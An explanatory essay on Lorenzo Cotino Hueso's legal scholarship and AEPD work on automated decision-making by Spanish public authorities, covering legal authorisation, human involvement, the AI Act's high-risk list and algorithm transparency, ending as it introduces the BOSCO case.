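# Lorenzo Cotino Hueso on automated decision-making in public administration

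## Who Cotino is, and which public systems need legal safeguards

Lorenzo Cotino Hueso is a Spanish constitutional lawyer who studies what public authorities owe people when software makes or shapes an official decision. He is a professor at the University of Valencia and, since February 2025, president of the Spanish data protection agency, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD). The software ranges from programs that calculate student grants to scoring systems that inspectors use to decide whom to visit. He writes about whether a system matters enough to need legal safeguards, what rule must authorise it, how far a person must take part, what the authority must publish, and how someone can challenge a bad result.

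When the government nominated Cotino to head Spain's Data Protection Agency, Iberian Lawyer reported that he had a doctorate in law and further degrees in fundamental rights and political science, and that he had worked as a magistrate and as a consultant on AI rules (*Lorenzo Cotino nominated head of Spain's Data Protection Agency*). A committee of the lower house of parliament heard him as the candidate on 19 February 2025 (Congreso de los Diputados, 2025). King Felipe VI signed the appointment six days later, in *Real Decreto 142/2025, de 25 de febrero* (2025), published in the official gazette, the BOE. He was still in post on 5 August 2026, when he signed a staffing resolution (BOE, 2026).

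Cotino's articles are arguments that a court may find persuasive or ignore, but the formal decisions of the AEPD, which he heads, have legal effect. Cotino Hueso's *Presentación de la Revista de Privacidad, Innovación y Tecnología* describes the agency as an independent authority with powers of supervision and control. Even that staffing resolution ends with deadlines for appealing it, one month to the agency itself and two months to the administrative courts. Other material is easier to mistake for the agency's official position. Its new journal selects papers by blind peer review, so it publishes scholars' opinions under the agency's name. Talks such as *Protección de datos en IA. Nuevos problemas a resolver* (2025), which Cotino gave as president, show how he thinks but don't commit the AEPD to a ruling.

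### The rules he works with

Law 39/2015 is Spain's general code of administrative procedure. It governs how an authority opens a case, investigates and decides, and when its acts are void or voidable. People can normally challenge the decision that ends a procedure, but they usually cannot separately challenge a preparatory act, such as choosing whom to inspect.

Article 41 of Law 40/2015, a companion statute on how the public sector operates, covers automated administrative action, which is an act within an administrative procedure that an authority carries out entirely by electronic means, without a public employee being directly involved. The authority must name the body that is responsible for the result if someone challenges it.

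Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that an organisation makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows these "solely automated" decisions only in limited cases and gives the person extra rights, including the right to ask for human intervention.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products. Annex III is more important for public bodies. It lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers and users must meet requirements on accuracy, risk assessment and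 human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Annex III list is exhaustive, and a listed use remains covered even if a human reviewer is added.

### Simple formulas count too

In *Los usos de la inteligencia artificial en el sector público* (2023), Cotino Hueso includes any computer system that applies a formula to data, however simple the formula, and as a general rule he adds automated systems that nobody would describe as artificial intelligence (AI). He declines at the outset to argue about what AI is; more than 55 definitions were already in circulation. "Public algorithm" is a convenient name for any automated, algorithmic or AI system that a public body uses, whether or not it learns from data.

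His reason is that bad data or a mistake in a simple formula is enough to spoil the final decision, even if an official formally takes it. For example, a housing office's spreadsheet might compare gross income with a limit that the law sets for net income. Families who qualify would lose their place, and a law that applied only to "AI" would not protect them because the spreadsheet uses no machine learning.

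Cotino considers a neural network more dangerous than a spreadsheet, because risk rises with complexity and above all with autonomy. He worries most about predictive and self-learning systems, since an authority that cannot explain an output will struggle to justify treating two people differently or to show that no relevant bias affected the result. But he wants the legal discussion to cover both simple and complex systems from the start, and he praises a Valencian statute, Law 1/2022, for applying publicity duties to "algorithmic or artificial intelligence systems" instead of AI alone.

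The figures he cites give this some support. An inventory by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre counted more than 600 public-sector uses of AI in the EU in 2022. About 58% involved machine learning, and 30% involved automated reasoning from facts and rules that people had encoded (some uses could involve both). So even among the tools that officials called AI, many did not depend on learning. His wider definition adds ordinary scripts and spreadsheets, and the inventory does not show how many of those are in use.

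The label is so broad that officials can't use it to decide which safeguards a particular system needs. They have to rely entirely on the criteria for sorting one system from another.

### What raises the level of safeguards

Cotino Hueso first considers a system's effect on the person, using the test in Article 22 of the GDPR of whether the output has legal effects or affects someone in a similarly significant way. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example, and European data protection authorities have added decisions on health services, jobs and access to education. He hesitates to exempt personalised public services, though they seem harmless by comparison. The same authorities accept that even targeted advertising can have a significant effect if it is intrusive or exploits people's vulnerabilities, and he sees no reason why a government's personalised messages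 should be exempt from that test.

Following Alexander Zlotnik, who has written on AI in Spanish public administration, Cotino argues that a system's error rate is a poor guide to how much harm it does. An error rate of 0.1% is more serious when the errors keep people in prison than when they award school grants by mistake. Cotino concludes that nobody can fix acceptable error rates in advance for all systems. The law can instead require the authority to analyse the errors, decide which ones it can accept, and act on the rest.

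Another factor is whether the output concerns a particular person. Software that decides whether a patient gets an operation or a student passes an exam affects people more than software that proposes the timing of traffic lights. Cotino argues that systems for planning and policy still need attention, because a biased model behind a general policy can disadvantage a whole neighbourhood without producing a decision about any named person. He also holds that a tool used only inside the administration can do harm, since it can select who gets an inspection or a fine.

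Whether a system needs legal safeguards also depends on its field of use and its degree of automation. The AI Act's high-risk list is a starting point for the field of use. In degree of automation, systems range from a word processor to one that decides with no official involved.

The danger also depends on the kind of judgement the software takes over. Spanish lawyers distinguish rule-bound acts, where the law dictates the result once the facts are known, from discretionary ones, where the authority has a choice. Cotino puts the automation of rule-bound acts near the bottom of his danger scale, next to translation software, provided that the system only follows the rule. Technical discretion, meaning expert judgement, is riskier. Political discretion and expert judgement that nobody can reduce to parameters rank higher still, and he suggests adding vague legal concepts to these upper levels.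 He agrees with Alejandro Huergo Lora, an administrative lawyer with whom he often differs, that predictive systems are the most dangerous because they add content of their own to what the law provides. The scale helps in deciding which systems to examine first, but those at the bottom are not necessarily safe, since the housing office's faulty spreadsheet is one of them.

Leaving defence and national security aside, he then ranks public uses from the greatest impact to the least:

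1. selecting or prioritising targets for inspection and enforcement, whether for crimes, administrative offences or fraud;
2. awarding contracts, subsidies and other government privileges;
3. personalising, prioritising or supporting services in health, education, employment and social care;
4. extracting and analysing information for policy-making, general monitoring and risk analysis;
5. managing internal organisation, staff, purchasing and technology;
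6. communicating with the public about their rights and duties, and about taking part.

The top entry, a tool that merely picks whom to inspect, is the contentious one. Huergo sees almost no legal relevance in it. Cotino answers that false positives and false negatives at that stage can seriously harm people's rights and lead to discrimination.

The fifth entry, "staff", looks too low. Cotino offers no method for combining his variables, so the ranking rests on broad labels. "Staff" covers both holiday rotas and software that sifts job applicants, which the AI Act lists as high-risk. In his 2025 talk, Cotino himself described a system that picks five CVs out of sixty before a person chooses among the five, and said that it strongly influences that decision. An official who relied on the ranking alone would give those applicants too little protection, so the variables are a better guide.

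### Why millions of cases call for a lower tolerance

Scale also changes how the other variables apply. An error rate of 0.1% produces three wrong decisions in a municipal scheme with 3,000 applicants, and a conscientious office might find all three. In a national scheme with four million applicants, the same rate produces 4,000 wrong decisions. A court that looks only at the individual claimant sees the same injury in both cases.

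Cotino Hueso thinks this is the wrong approach. In his view, a court or authority deciding whether a bias is large enough to matter should weigh the danger of repeating it in countless future cases and the benefit of stopping it now. He also expects errors to lead to more errors. Wrong decisions become data that later systems learn from, and the groups that lost out the first time look worse the next. The expected harm is roughly the error rate times the number of cases times the harm done by each error. Zlotnik's warning is about the harm done by each error. Cotino brings in the number of cases, and the feedback loop may also raise the error rate.

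So he wants to "recalibrate" the thresholds for systems in mass use. Courts have often required a very large or considerable gap between groups to find indirect discrimination. For algorithms he would accept much smaller gaps, relying on the EU Court of Justice's judgment in case C-167/97.

A lower tolerance for software errors seems right, but Cotino gives no number and doesn't say what to compare it with. If human officials wrongly reject one applicant in fifty, a strict limit for software could rule out a system that makes fewer mistakes than they do. Cotino was aware of this risk by the time of his 2025 talk, where he said that a robust, audited and transparent system can be more objective than some human decisions. The argument for a lower tolerance is strongest for errors that an authority could have found by testing but didn't look for.

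### The fraud tools missing from the high-risk list

The drafts of the AI Act that Cotino was working from in 2023 classed police risk scores, school admissions and decisions on essential benefits as high-risk, but not the tools that authorities use to pursue tax and social security fraud, money laundering, breaches of labour law or traffic offences. Cotino called this choice inadmissible, given how fast such tools were spreading and how opaque they were. He objected to this omission rather than to the length of the high-risk list. He cites an estimate that the list would cover a third of public AI systems, compared with a tenth of all systems, public and private.

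The adopted Act supports Cotino's position on tax. Recital 59, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes systems used in tax and customs authorities' administrative proceedings from the high-risk law-enforcement category. It also excludes those used in the administrative work of units that analyse suspected money laundering. The European Commission's draft guidelines, published for consultation on 19 May 2026, exclude administrative offences from that category altogether. Labour inspection and traffic penalties have no separate entry in the Act's high-risk list. A system can still fall within the law-enforcement category if an authority uses it to detect crimes. Because a national "administrative" label does not settle what counts as a crime in EU law, some borderline cases could be litigated.

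His complaint about social security is now partly out of date, because Annex III covers systems for granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming essential benefits. One of the European Commission's examples is software that searches sickness-benefit applications for signs of fraud and passes the suspicious ones to a case handler. The Commission classes it as high-risk even though a person makes the final assessment, because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay or refusal. That entry protects only natural persons, so a tool that checks only companies' social security contributions would seem to fall outside it.

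The same guidelines do not class a customs system that flags goods likely to break the rules as high-risk, although it flags cases for an official, as the tool in the previous example does. The Commission can fairly reply that people who apply for benefits tend to depend on them and to be in a vulnerable position. That is a good reason to protect claimants first, but a weaker one for leaving out a self-employed plumber who faces a tax audit every year because of a biased score, so Cotino's objection still stands on this point.

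EU legislators have since accepted part of this argument. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the AI Act, extends permission to process sensitive data for detecting bias to systems outside the high-risk category. Its recitals explain that bias in risk-scoring tools for permits and licences can restrict rights or shut groups out of public services. Cotino has kept to his view in office, saying in the 2025 talk that uses outside the high-risk category can still have a serious impact from a data protection standpoint and need rigorous analysis. Other administrative lawyers view the Act more favourably. *The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law* acknowledges an initial disappointment but calls the law a remarkable step forward that addresses many of the concerns about automated administration. The two assessments are compatible because Cotino's criticism concerns systems that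 the high-risk rules don't cover.

The amending act postpones the main duties even for the uses listed in Annex III, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in service by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but if it is intended for public authorities, its makers and users must comply by 2 August 2030. A Spanish benefits office that starts using a fraud-scoring tool today could therefore run it for more than three and a half years before the high-risk duties apply. Until then, if the tool uses personal data, the office is still accountable for it under the GDPR and Spanish administrative law.

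## What must authorise a system, and how far people must be involved

A Spanish public body needs a legal power for everything it does, including its use of software. The law can grant that power in detail or in general terms, and Cotino Hueso uses a sliding scale to decide how much detail is needed. He wants the most explicit rules where software helps an authority to punish people, restrict their rights or determine whether they can exercise a right. He accepts looser rules where the authority is extending rights or providing a service, as in health care and education. The detail required also depends on the system's impact, its degree of automation and the technology behind it.

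This is easy to apply to a traffic fine but harder to apply to a benefit. A school-admissions program, for example, gives places to some children and denies them to others. Under Cotino's wording about determining whether people can exercise a right, such a program probably falls towards the strict end, though he doesn't work through a case like this. He argues separately that systems that treat groups differently, especially groups that often suffer discrimination, need a statute, or at least a general rule or decision, that permits the difference. He bases this on his reading of Spain's equality statute, Law 15/2022, though he admits that its wording isn't very clear.

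### Design choices that no rule mentions

A bigger difficulty is that legal rules rarely cover the choices that matter most, such as which training data to use, which errors to tolerate and the score above which a file goes to an inspector. Spanish law accepts that a power can be implicit in a task, so an inspectorate with a statutory duty to fight fraud can argue that it may choose its own tools. Cotino Hueso concedes that officials will probably take the most important steps in designing, configuring and evaluating a system under such implied powers. He also thinks that when a system is unlawful, these steps are usually the reason.

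Central government must issue a resolution authorising any system it uses for automated administrative action, and Catalonia has a similar rule. This authorisation is the one formal checkpoint, but Cotino expects the resolutions to leave out most of the design decisions.

Parliament can't fill the gap alone, because it can't vote every time an office adjusts a risk threshold. But a statute could set the purpose, the data and kinds of analysis the authority may use, and the safeguards, and require the authority to record the rest. Without something like this, the sliding scale controls whether an authority may have a system but has little effect on how the system behaves.

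### When personal data require a statute

The scale matters less once a system processes personal data, because data protection law then sets a minimum. Cotino Hueso first sets consent aside, quoting a 2018 legal report in which the AEPD explained that citizens and the administration don't deal as equals, so an authority should normally rely on a legal obligation or a public-interest task instead. Under the GDPR, that obligation or task must have a basis in EU or national law. He concludes that in most cases the authority needs a statute and a regulation isn't enough. If the system makes solely automated decisions, Article 22 normally adds a separate requirement that the law authorise them.

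The GDPR doesn't require an act of parliament. Recital 41 leaves the form of the legal basis to each country's constitutional order. Cotino's conclusion therefore depends on Spanish law, and he argues in a footnote that Spanish constitutional case law allows only a statute.

Spain's data protection act, Organic Law 3/2018, partly supports Cotino. Under Article 8, a public body can rely on a public-interest task to process personal data only if a rule with the rank of statute gave it the relevant competence. But a tax agency with a statutory duty to check returns could argue that it already meets this requirement, even if no statute mentions its risk-scoring software. That reading seems fair for a tool that sorts incoming mail, but Cotino's stricter reading is better for one that profiles millions of taxpayers, because otherwise the profiling could go ahead without parliament ever having considered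 it.

In July 2026, the AEPD addressed its *Recomendaciones para fortalecer el cumplimiento de la normativa de protección de datos* to central government. The agency acknowledged that some questions still cause doubt in the public sector and promised guidance on what makes processing by public bodies lawful, especially when they exercise official powers.

As president, Cotino Hueso has taken a strict view on reusing data. In his November 2025 talk he described an office that buys a tool to filter CVs, where the applicants' data are then also used to train the model. He called this unacceptable without proper legal cover. He recognised that the same rule makes it hard for authorities to train systems on their own data, and said it was up to legislators to solve the problem.

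Using sensitive data, such as health records, political opinions and biometric identifiers, requires much stronger legal authorisation. The leading Spanish case is Constitutional Court judgment 76/2019, of 22 May, which struck down a provision that let political parties collect data on people's political opinions for their election campaigns. Parliament had not identified the essential public interest that justified the collection or written the safeguards into the statute.

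Cotino Hueso applies this to public algorithms. The statute must clearly authorise the specific processing and justify it, generally by an essential public interest. It must also set out the limits and the concrete safeguards that compensate for the intrusion. A statute that promised "adequate safeguards" but left them to a later regulation would not meet these requirements.

### Does any Spanish system pass?

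In 2023 Cotino Hueso found it hard to think of any public AI system in Spain that met these requirements. His best candidate was Valencia's Law 22/2018, which set up early-warning alerts for malpractice inside the regional administration. He considers it fairly thorough, but adds that the AEPD, in a little-known report, had found the regulation insufficient.

The Valencian system is a poor test of a standard for sensitive data, because it wasn't supposed to handle any. The AEPD was also probably judging an earlier text, since its report has a 2017 reference number and the statute dates from November 2018.

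Cotino's other evidence comes from regional laws on digital administration, several of which let authorities offer people personalised services. He approves of the provisions in Catalonia and Aragon but thinks neither would be enough for sensitive data. He finds Extremadura's too general. Galicia's relies on consent, which he thinks works only for fairly trivial information services or where people have an alternative. He doesn't go through the health or social security legislation, under which authorities handle a great deal of sensitive data. His claim that "hardly any system complies" is an informed lawyer's impression rather than a count.

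He also points to the German Constitutional Court's judgment of 16 February 2023. Hesse and Hamburg had passed laws letting the police link their databases and analyse them automatically to prevent crimes. The court found both laws unconstitutional because they permitted far-reaching analysis without requiring a sufficiently specific danger. The more data the police may use, and the more powerful the analysis, the tighter the statute has to be. Cotino thinks Spain would not come close to meeting these requirements.

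The judgment doesn't bind Spain. It would be an odd standard for a program that calculates grants, but it is a reasonable one for predictive policing or for fraud detection that combines many databases. The German court also dealt with implied powers more directly than Cotino does. It allowed parliament to share the detailed rule-making with the administration, provided that the rules as a whole are sufficient and the statute itself sets the essential limits.

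### Six levels of automation

A legal basis determines whether the authority may use the system. How much of the decision the authority may hand over to it is a separate question, for which Cotino Hueso borrows six levels from the researcher Ulrik Roehl, as the Spanish legal scholar Leonor Moral Soriano presents them. The levels resemble the scale engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the software does | Example |
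|---|---|---|
| Minimal automation | Helps with writing; the official decides everything | A word processor and a checklist |
| Data retrieval | Collects and presents the relevant facts | Extracting grant applicants' data from government databases |
| Procedural steps | Also suggests what to do next | A US scheme for disabled children that sends complex cases to an official |
| Assisted decision | Proposes a few outcomes, or a single one | The same scheme, when it recommends an outcome |
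| Automated decision | Decides without an official | Setting the amount of a grant |
| Autonomous decision | Decides without an official, using a model that keeps learning | (none given) |

The last two levels involve people equally little and differ in their technology, so the scale stops measuring human involvement where the legal argument is most intense. Cotino sees another limit to the scale, because a fully automated output may be only one part of a longer procedure, and a person may supervise the system in general without looking at individual cases. He would still treat the decisions of such a system as fully automated.

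### Must a person take every decision?

The Milan administrative lawyer Diana-Urania Galetta (2022), in *Derechos y garantías concretas respecto del uso por los poderes públicos*, rejects any automated decision that takes effect outside the administration, even when the law dictates the result. She doubts that any decision is purely rule-bound. She accepts that authorities may use AI to prepare a file, but says the official in charge must check the output and make the decision.

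One of her reasons is that an authority must explain its decisions, but it may be impossible to reconstruct how a self-learning system reached its result. This is a good argument against opaque models, but it doesn't apply to a grants formula that anyone can read. Her argument from procedure is stronger. People have a right to take part, to put their case and to have someone consider it, so even an accurate decision can be unlawful because of how the authority reached it. She relies on a 2018 ruling by the regional administrative court of Lazio about an algorithm that assigned teachers to schools. The court held that even a perfect system could not replace an official's own investigation and judgement.

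Cotino Hueso finds this too sweeping. He would let a system decide directly where officials have little or no discretion, provided it has adequate legal and technical support. A formal decision still belongs to an administrative body, whether or not a person took part. He accepts that people must supervise how the system works overall, but thinks officials need not review every file when nobody has complained.

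Galetta is arguing for what the law should be, and the existing law she cites supports Cotino more than she acknowledges. In a 2019 judgment that she reads as agreeing with her, Italy's Council of State favoured automatic processing of large numbers of applications under fixed rules, as long as judges could fully examine the algorithm. The French conditions that she finds interesting apply to decisions based on an algorithm alone, which implies that such decisions can be lawful. She quotes a German provision on acts that officials issue with the help of machines, but Section 35a of the same code permits fully automated acts where a legal rule allows them and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement, which is close to what Cotino proposes. The GDPR also lets national law authorise solely automated decisions if that law protects the people affected.

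Whether it works better to review each file or to test the system depends on the kind of error. In the housing office's spreadsheet, gross income was confused with net. An official who reviewed every file using that spreadsheet would probably approve every wrong refusal, while a colleague who tested the formula once would find the fault. But if a clerk typed an extra zero in one applicant's income, only someone who looked at that file would notice, because the formula itself would pass the test.

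So general supervision needs to include checks on a sample of files, and Cotino relies too heavily on nobody having complained. One of the examples of automated decisions on Roehl's scale is software that tells people they owe money for overpaid benefits. It starts recovering the debt if they don't object in time, and people who never open the letter don't complain. Cotino also leaves open what counts as adequate technical support, though his whole case depends on it.

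Galetta's line also has a weakness, because it sets the strictest limit on the final act and allows AI in the preparatory phase. Authorities choose whom to inspect in that phase, and this use is at the top of Cotino's ranking. Galetta insists that an official check the system's results, but an inspector can check a flagged file carefully without learning which files the system did not flag.

### When the human signature is a formality

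Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 41 of Law 40/2015 apply only when no human is involved, so an authority can try to avoid them by having an official sign whatever the system proposes. Cotino Hueso calls this a dangerous flight from the law. Avoiding Article 22 is more serious for the citizen than avoiding Article 41, whose guarantees he considers meagre.

European data protection authorities partly closed the gap in 2018 by setting a test that human involvement must be meaningful, not a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and the organisation must record the degree of human involvement in its impact assessment. Spain's non-binding Charter of Digital Rights goes further and calls for an impact assessment of semi-automated public decisions too.

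Cotino worries that the AI Act's duty of human oversight could reopen the gap, because an authority might argue that a supervised system no longer makes solely automated decisions. He rejects that result and adds that the general duties of good administration and due process apply in any case.

The EU Court of Justice strengthened the protection in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it about her score, and the agency maintained that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the court had ruled otherwise, neither company would have owed her the safeguards of Article 22.

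In his 2025 talk, Cotino Hueso said that recent judgments of the court extend protection to decisions that rest substantially on automated processing, though he didn't name SCHUFA. The same reasoning applies to an authority that runs its own scoring tool, because what matters is how heavily the official relies on the score. It doesn't settle whether being picked for an inspection affects someone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, which is the question most worth litigating for fraud tools.

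Cotino also told his audience that a reviewer needs enough training and knowledge to question the result. Yet in the same talk he suggested that officials might sometimes have to justify departing from a system's recommendation, as they do when they contradict a technical report. This would work against the meaningful-involvement test, because busy officials will agree with the system if only disagreement requires written reasons.

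In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of the cases in which organisations may make decisions solely by automated means. Authorisation by law, which public bodies normally need, would stay on the list. The GDPR reform was still a proposal in May 2026, when Cotino discussed other parts of it at an event in Madrid, according to apd.cat's *The AEPD warns in Madrid that AI demands more human control* (2026).

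### What the AEPD has done under Cotino

The AEPD sets stricter rules for itself than Cotino's academic work would require of others. Its *Política general para el uso de IA generativa en procesos administrativos* (2025) bans solely automated decisions wherever the agency uses generative AI. If a tool supports decisions that affect fundamental rights or have legal effects, a person must always validate the output first.

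This looks like Galetta's rule, but it doesn't show that Cotino has changed his mind. A generative model doesn't just apply a legal formula, so his exception for rule-bound decisions wouldn't cover it. The policy is also purely internal. The AEPD offered it to other administrations as a model in its July 2026 recommendations, but the chapter on AI contains no rule on automated decisions for ministries to follow.

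The policy's most practical safeguard is a workload check on whether staff can review the output effectively. An official who has to approve 200 proposals in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, which is too little for a real review, however well trained the official is. The AEPD has reason to apply the check to itself, since it plans to use AI to prioritise incoming complaints. Cotino said in his 2025 talk that the agency turns away more than 90% of complaints for lack of substance. Staff who see so many weak complaints will be tempted to trust the AI when it ranks one low.

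In October 2026, the AEPD (2026) used its formal powers to warn two town councils that were planning video surveillance with AI. One project included facial detection or recognition. The other would let operators search for people by clothing, hair, sex or age group, or from a photograph. According to Diario Sabemos' *Dos ayuntamientos, uno gobernado por PP y Vox y otro por PSOE* (2026), a right-wing coalition ran one council and a left-wing coalition the other.

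Neither council had begun processing data, and the AEPD did not rule the technology out. It told them that a tool's availability doesn't justify its use, and that they needed a specific purpose and an analysis of necessity and proportionality. It also wants data protection to shape how authorities buy, select and configure such systems. Officials tend to make these design choices under implied powers, so the GDPR gives the agency a way to intervene in them before any citizen has a decision to challenge.

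Cotino has been more permissive on biometric data than his writing on sensitive data might suggest. At the Madrid event he welcomed the Commission's proposal to relax the GDPR's limits on biometric processing, apd.cat reported, and he announced an update to the agency's guidance. The AEPD (2026) published a new guide on biometric access control on 3 December.

He also said in Madrid that AI will need more human control, but that much of the supervision will have to be automated because there is already more to supervise than people can handle. This fits his preference for supervising the system over reviewing each file. In the 2025 talk, his example was deepfakes, which people can hardly detect without technical help. An automated monitor could compare every housing refusal with the applicant's tax record overnight, which no team of officials could do. But if its designers also confused gross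 with net income, it would confirm every mistake, so someone independent of them still has to test the monitor against files that people have worked out by hand.

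## Whether public algorithms are regulations, and what must be published

People outside an authority can test a program only if they know that it exists and how it works. Spanish administrative lawyers disagree about whether to secure that knowledge by treating the program as a regulation, meaning a general binding rule made by the executive. The executive has to draft a regulation through a set procedure and publish it, and people can challenge it in court, but usually none of this applies to software.

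### Boix Palop's argument

Andrés Boix Palop, an administrative lawyer at Cotino's university, argued in *Los algoritmos son reglamentos* (2020) that the programs authorities use to make decisions are regulations because they serve the same function as legal rules, and that they should have the same guarantees.

Boix Palop (2026), in *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos*, argues that a program that settles applications is in substance a regulation. A rule, in his account, tells officials in advance how to treat a certain kind of case and limits their freedom to decide otherwise. He takes from the legal theorist Hans Kelsen the idea that this function makes something a rule, whatever its grammatical form. The program qualifies because it also fixes the answer in advance. He adds, drawing on the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig, that people's real rights depend more and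 more on computer code.

The housing office's spreadsheet shows why this is attractive, because the office held families to the income limit in the spreadsheet instead of the one in the law.

If programs were classed as regulations, authorities would have to involve the public in drafting them and would have to evaluate them before and after they came into use. Authorities would also have to publish the source code (the instructions that programmers write) and keep it open to everyone, as they do with the text of a regulation. A citizen could challenge a program directly, before any official had applied it, or indirectly, by appealing against a decision and arguing that the program behind it was unlawful.

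Boix doesn't extend this to every program. In 2020 he excluded word processors and purely mechanical calculation, arguing that the decision doesn't depend on them. He also accepts that guarantees designed for written rules need adapting. With machine learning, the code alone may explain little, so he wants authorities to disclose the training data and technical parameters too. He qualifies his demand for the full source code with "whenever possible".

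### Acts, calculators and other labels

Alejandro Huergo Lora thinks no single label fits all public algorithms. According to De la Sierra's (2021) review of *La regulación de los algoritmos*, which Huergo edited, he argues that algorithms do different jobs in different procedures and that only the predictive ones are really new. He also thinks access to the code matters less than getting officials to apply the law when the program makes a mistake.

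According to Boix Palop, Huergo prefers to compare algorithms to administrative acts, the decisions authorities take in particular cases. He sees a program that applies fixed rules as a calculator, and a request for its code as a request to look inside an official's mind. The calculator comparison works when claimants can see the figures and redo the sum, but less well when the program returns only yes or no. Officials normally have to give reasons when they refuse an application, so nobody needs to look inside their minds.

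Cotino Hueso reports that Italy's Council of State, in decision 2270/2019, called a public algorithm a "computerised administrative act", to which all the principles governing administrative acts apply. The administrative courts must be able to know and review the algorithm fully. This helps someone who is already in court, but an ordinary administrative act doesn't go through the drafting procedure for regulations, so the Italian label gives the public less say before a program comes into use.

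### Is the dispute sterile?

Cotino Hueso considers the debate over whether public algorithms are regulations largely pointless, and compares it to arguing about the sex of angels. He has no doubt that guarantees of transparency and participation must cover public algorithms. He would secure these guarantees through new legislation and an updated interpretation of existing law, and thinks changing the definition of a regulation is very probably unnecessary.

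Cotino Hueso decides an algorithm's legal status case by case. He rejects theories that treat an algorithm as an internal matter unconnected with the decisions it produces, but he also refuses to automatically give every algorithm the legal effects of a formal decision. Following Salvatore Palumbo, an Italian-trained scholar of algorithmic transparency, he says an algorithm can belong to both an authority's organisation and its decision-making, to degrees that vary with the activity. A program that sorts incoming mail might count as internal, while one that sets the amount of a grant would not.

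Boix could reply that if a program is already a regulation, the guarantees for regulations apply today, without waiting for parliament. Cotino's own complaints strengthen this reply. In December 2023 he wrote that the planned reform of the national transparency law left algorithms out, although its drafters had Valencia's example to follow.

But calling algorithms regulations only means waiting for the courts instead of parliament. Boix acknowledges that most Spanish scholars have rejected his thesis so far, and few authorities will put their code out to consultation on a law professor's advice. If a court did adopt the label, the effects would be hard to contain. Almost no existing program has been through the drafting procedure for regulations, so most would be open to annulment. Correcting a bug would mean amending a regulation, and the housing office might need months to replace "gross"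 with "net". Boix can answer that the procedure needs adapting to software, but legislators or courts would then have to decide which guarantees apply to which programs, as Cotino was asking them to do.

### What authorities should publish

Cotino Hueso (2023), in *Transparencia de la inteligencia artificial pública*, separates external transparency, which informs the public and the people affected, from internal transparency, which informs operators, auditors, supervisors and courts. As with the legal basis, how much transparency an authority must provide depends on impact, automation and technology, factors he takes here from Dutch government guidelines. He also suggests that greater openness can justify relaxing other safeguards, which seems right only if someone outside the authority reads what it publishes.

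He proposes giving access in layers. A short, plain description would serve most people, with more technical detail beneath it. Some layers would be open only to certain readers. Access could range from everyone to only public authorities, who would see the information in a specified place and under a duty of confidentiality. Between these extremes, the law could let a researcher or an affected group see sensitive material for a stated purpose, and make them liable if they leaked it.

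Layered disclosure would help most with tools that select people for inspection. A tax office could publish the tool's purpose, data sources and error rates without telling evaders which score triggers a visit. An independent auditor could check the score. But an authority could put everything awkward in the restricted layer, so the law needs to set a minimum for what the public layer contains.

### Where Spanish law falls short

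Law 19/2013, the national transparency statute, has no rule on algorithms. Authorities may publish information about them voluntarily, but Cotino Hueso finds no duty to do so. People can request this information because the statute defines public information as content in any format, but the results vary. In 2020 he asked the Valencian government 17 questions about its early-warning system and got a favourable answer within a month. When a team from the University of Valencia and Amnesty International asked about police biometrics, the Civil Guard cited a 1986 cabinet decision that classified information about its units' equipment.

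People also need to know that a system exists before they can ask about it. Cotino argues that if a system processes personal data, authorities must already disclose it in the public inventories of data processing that the law requires. He admits that these inventories are hard to follow systematically.

Royal Decree 203/2021 goes a little further for central government. It requires the central government's website to carry an up-to-date list of automated administrative actions, describing each one's design and operation, accountability arrangements, and the data used to configure and train it. The list covers only acts with no direct human involvement, so it excludes a risk score that an inspector considers. Cotino also reports trouble finding any of the resolutions that are supposed to authorise these systems.

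Valencia's Law 1/2022 is the rule Cotino likes best. Article 16.1(l) requires authorities to publish a list of algorithmic or AI systems that affect administrative procedures or public services. Each entry must describe in understandable terms how the system is designed and works, state its risk level, and give a contact point. Cotino praises the article for covering public services as well as procedures, because much of what authorities do with software never becomes a formal act. The article also seems to cover a tool that only picks whom to inspect, since that choice affects the procedure that follows.

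He says the article's weak point is that it doesn't specify the information precisely enough. It sets no scale for the level of risk and doesn't mention error rates or training data. An office could write two vague sentences, call the risk "low" and claim to have complied. The Charter of Digital Rights is more exact, since it calls for information on the data used, the margin of error and whether the system decides or only advises.

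From 2022, Cotino coordinated a report on how to set up the algorithm register that this article requires. Boix, who disagrees with him over the label, was one of the five co-authors. Cotino concluded from the experience that registers are not easy to introduce. He wants to move beyond voluntary ones such as those in Helsinki and Amsterdam.

Barcelona's protocol of December 2022 requires an algorithmic impact report from an independent advisory council before the city contracts for a high-risk system. The city also promised a public register and access to the code of algorithms that it develops itself or applies in public policies.

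Cotino ends his article by proposing reforms that would write these local experiments into general law. Registers would be compulsory, with minimum contents, and would absorb the lists under Royal Decree 203/2021 and the data-processing inventories so that people no longer had to search several websites. He would follow Barcelona in linking transparency to procurement, and would sometimes let outsiders run a system to examine its results. Authorities would have to give access to source code or justify withholding it, under rules on the burden of proof. He also wants specific provisions for algorithms that authorities use before opening an inspection or a penalty case, because he says this use is common and usually escapes legal control.

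The duty to justify secrecy is probably the most valuable of these proposals. People can learn from a register that a program exists, but rarely enough to discover that it is misapplying the law.

### BOSCO

Spain's leading case on access to source code concerns BOSCO, a fairly simple program that checks who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. Electricity suppliers enter an applicant's details and BOSCO returns a green or red flag, which the suppliers must follow. It gives a reason when it can't complete the check, but not when it finds that someone doesn't qualify.

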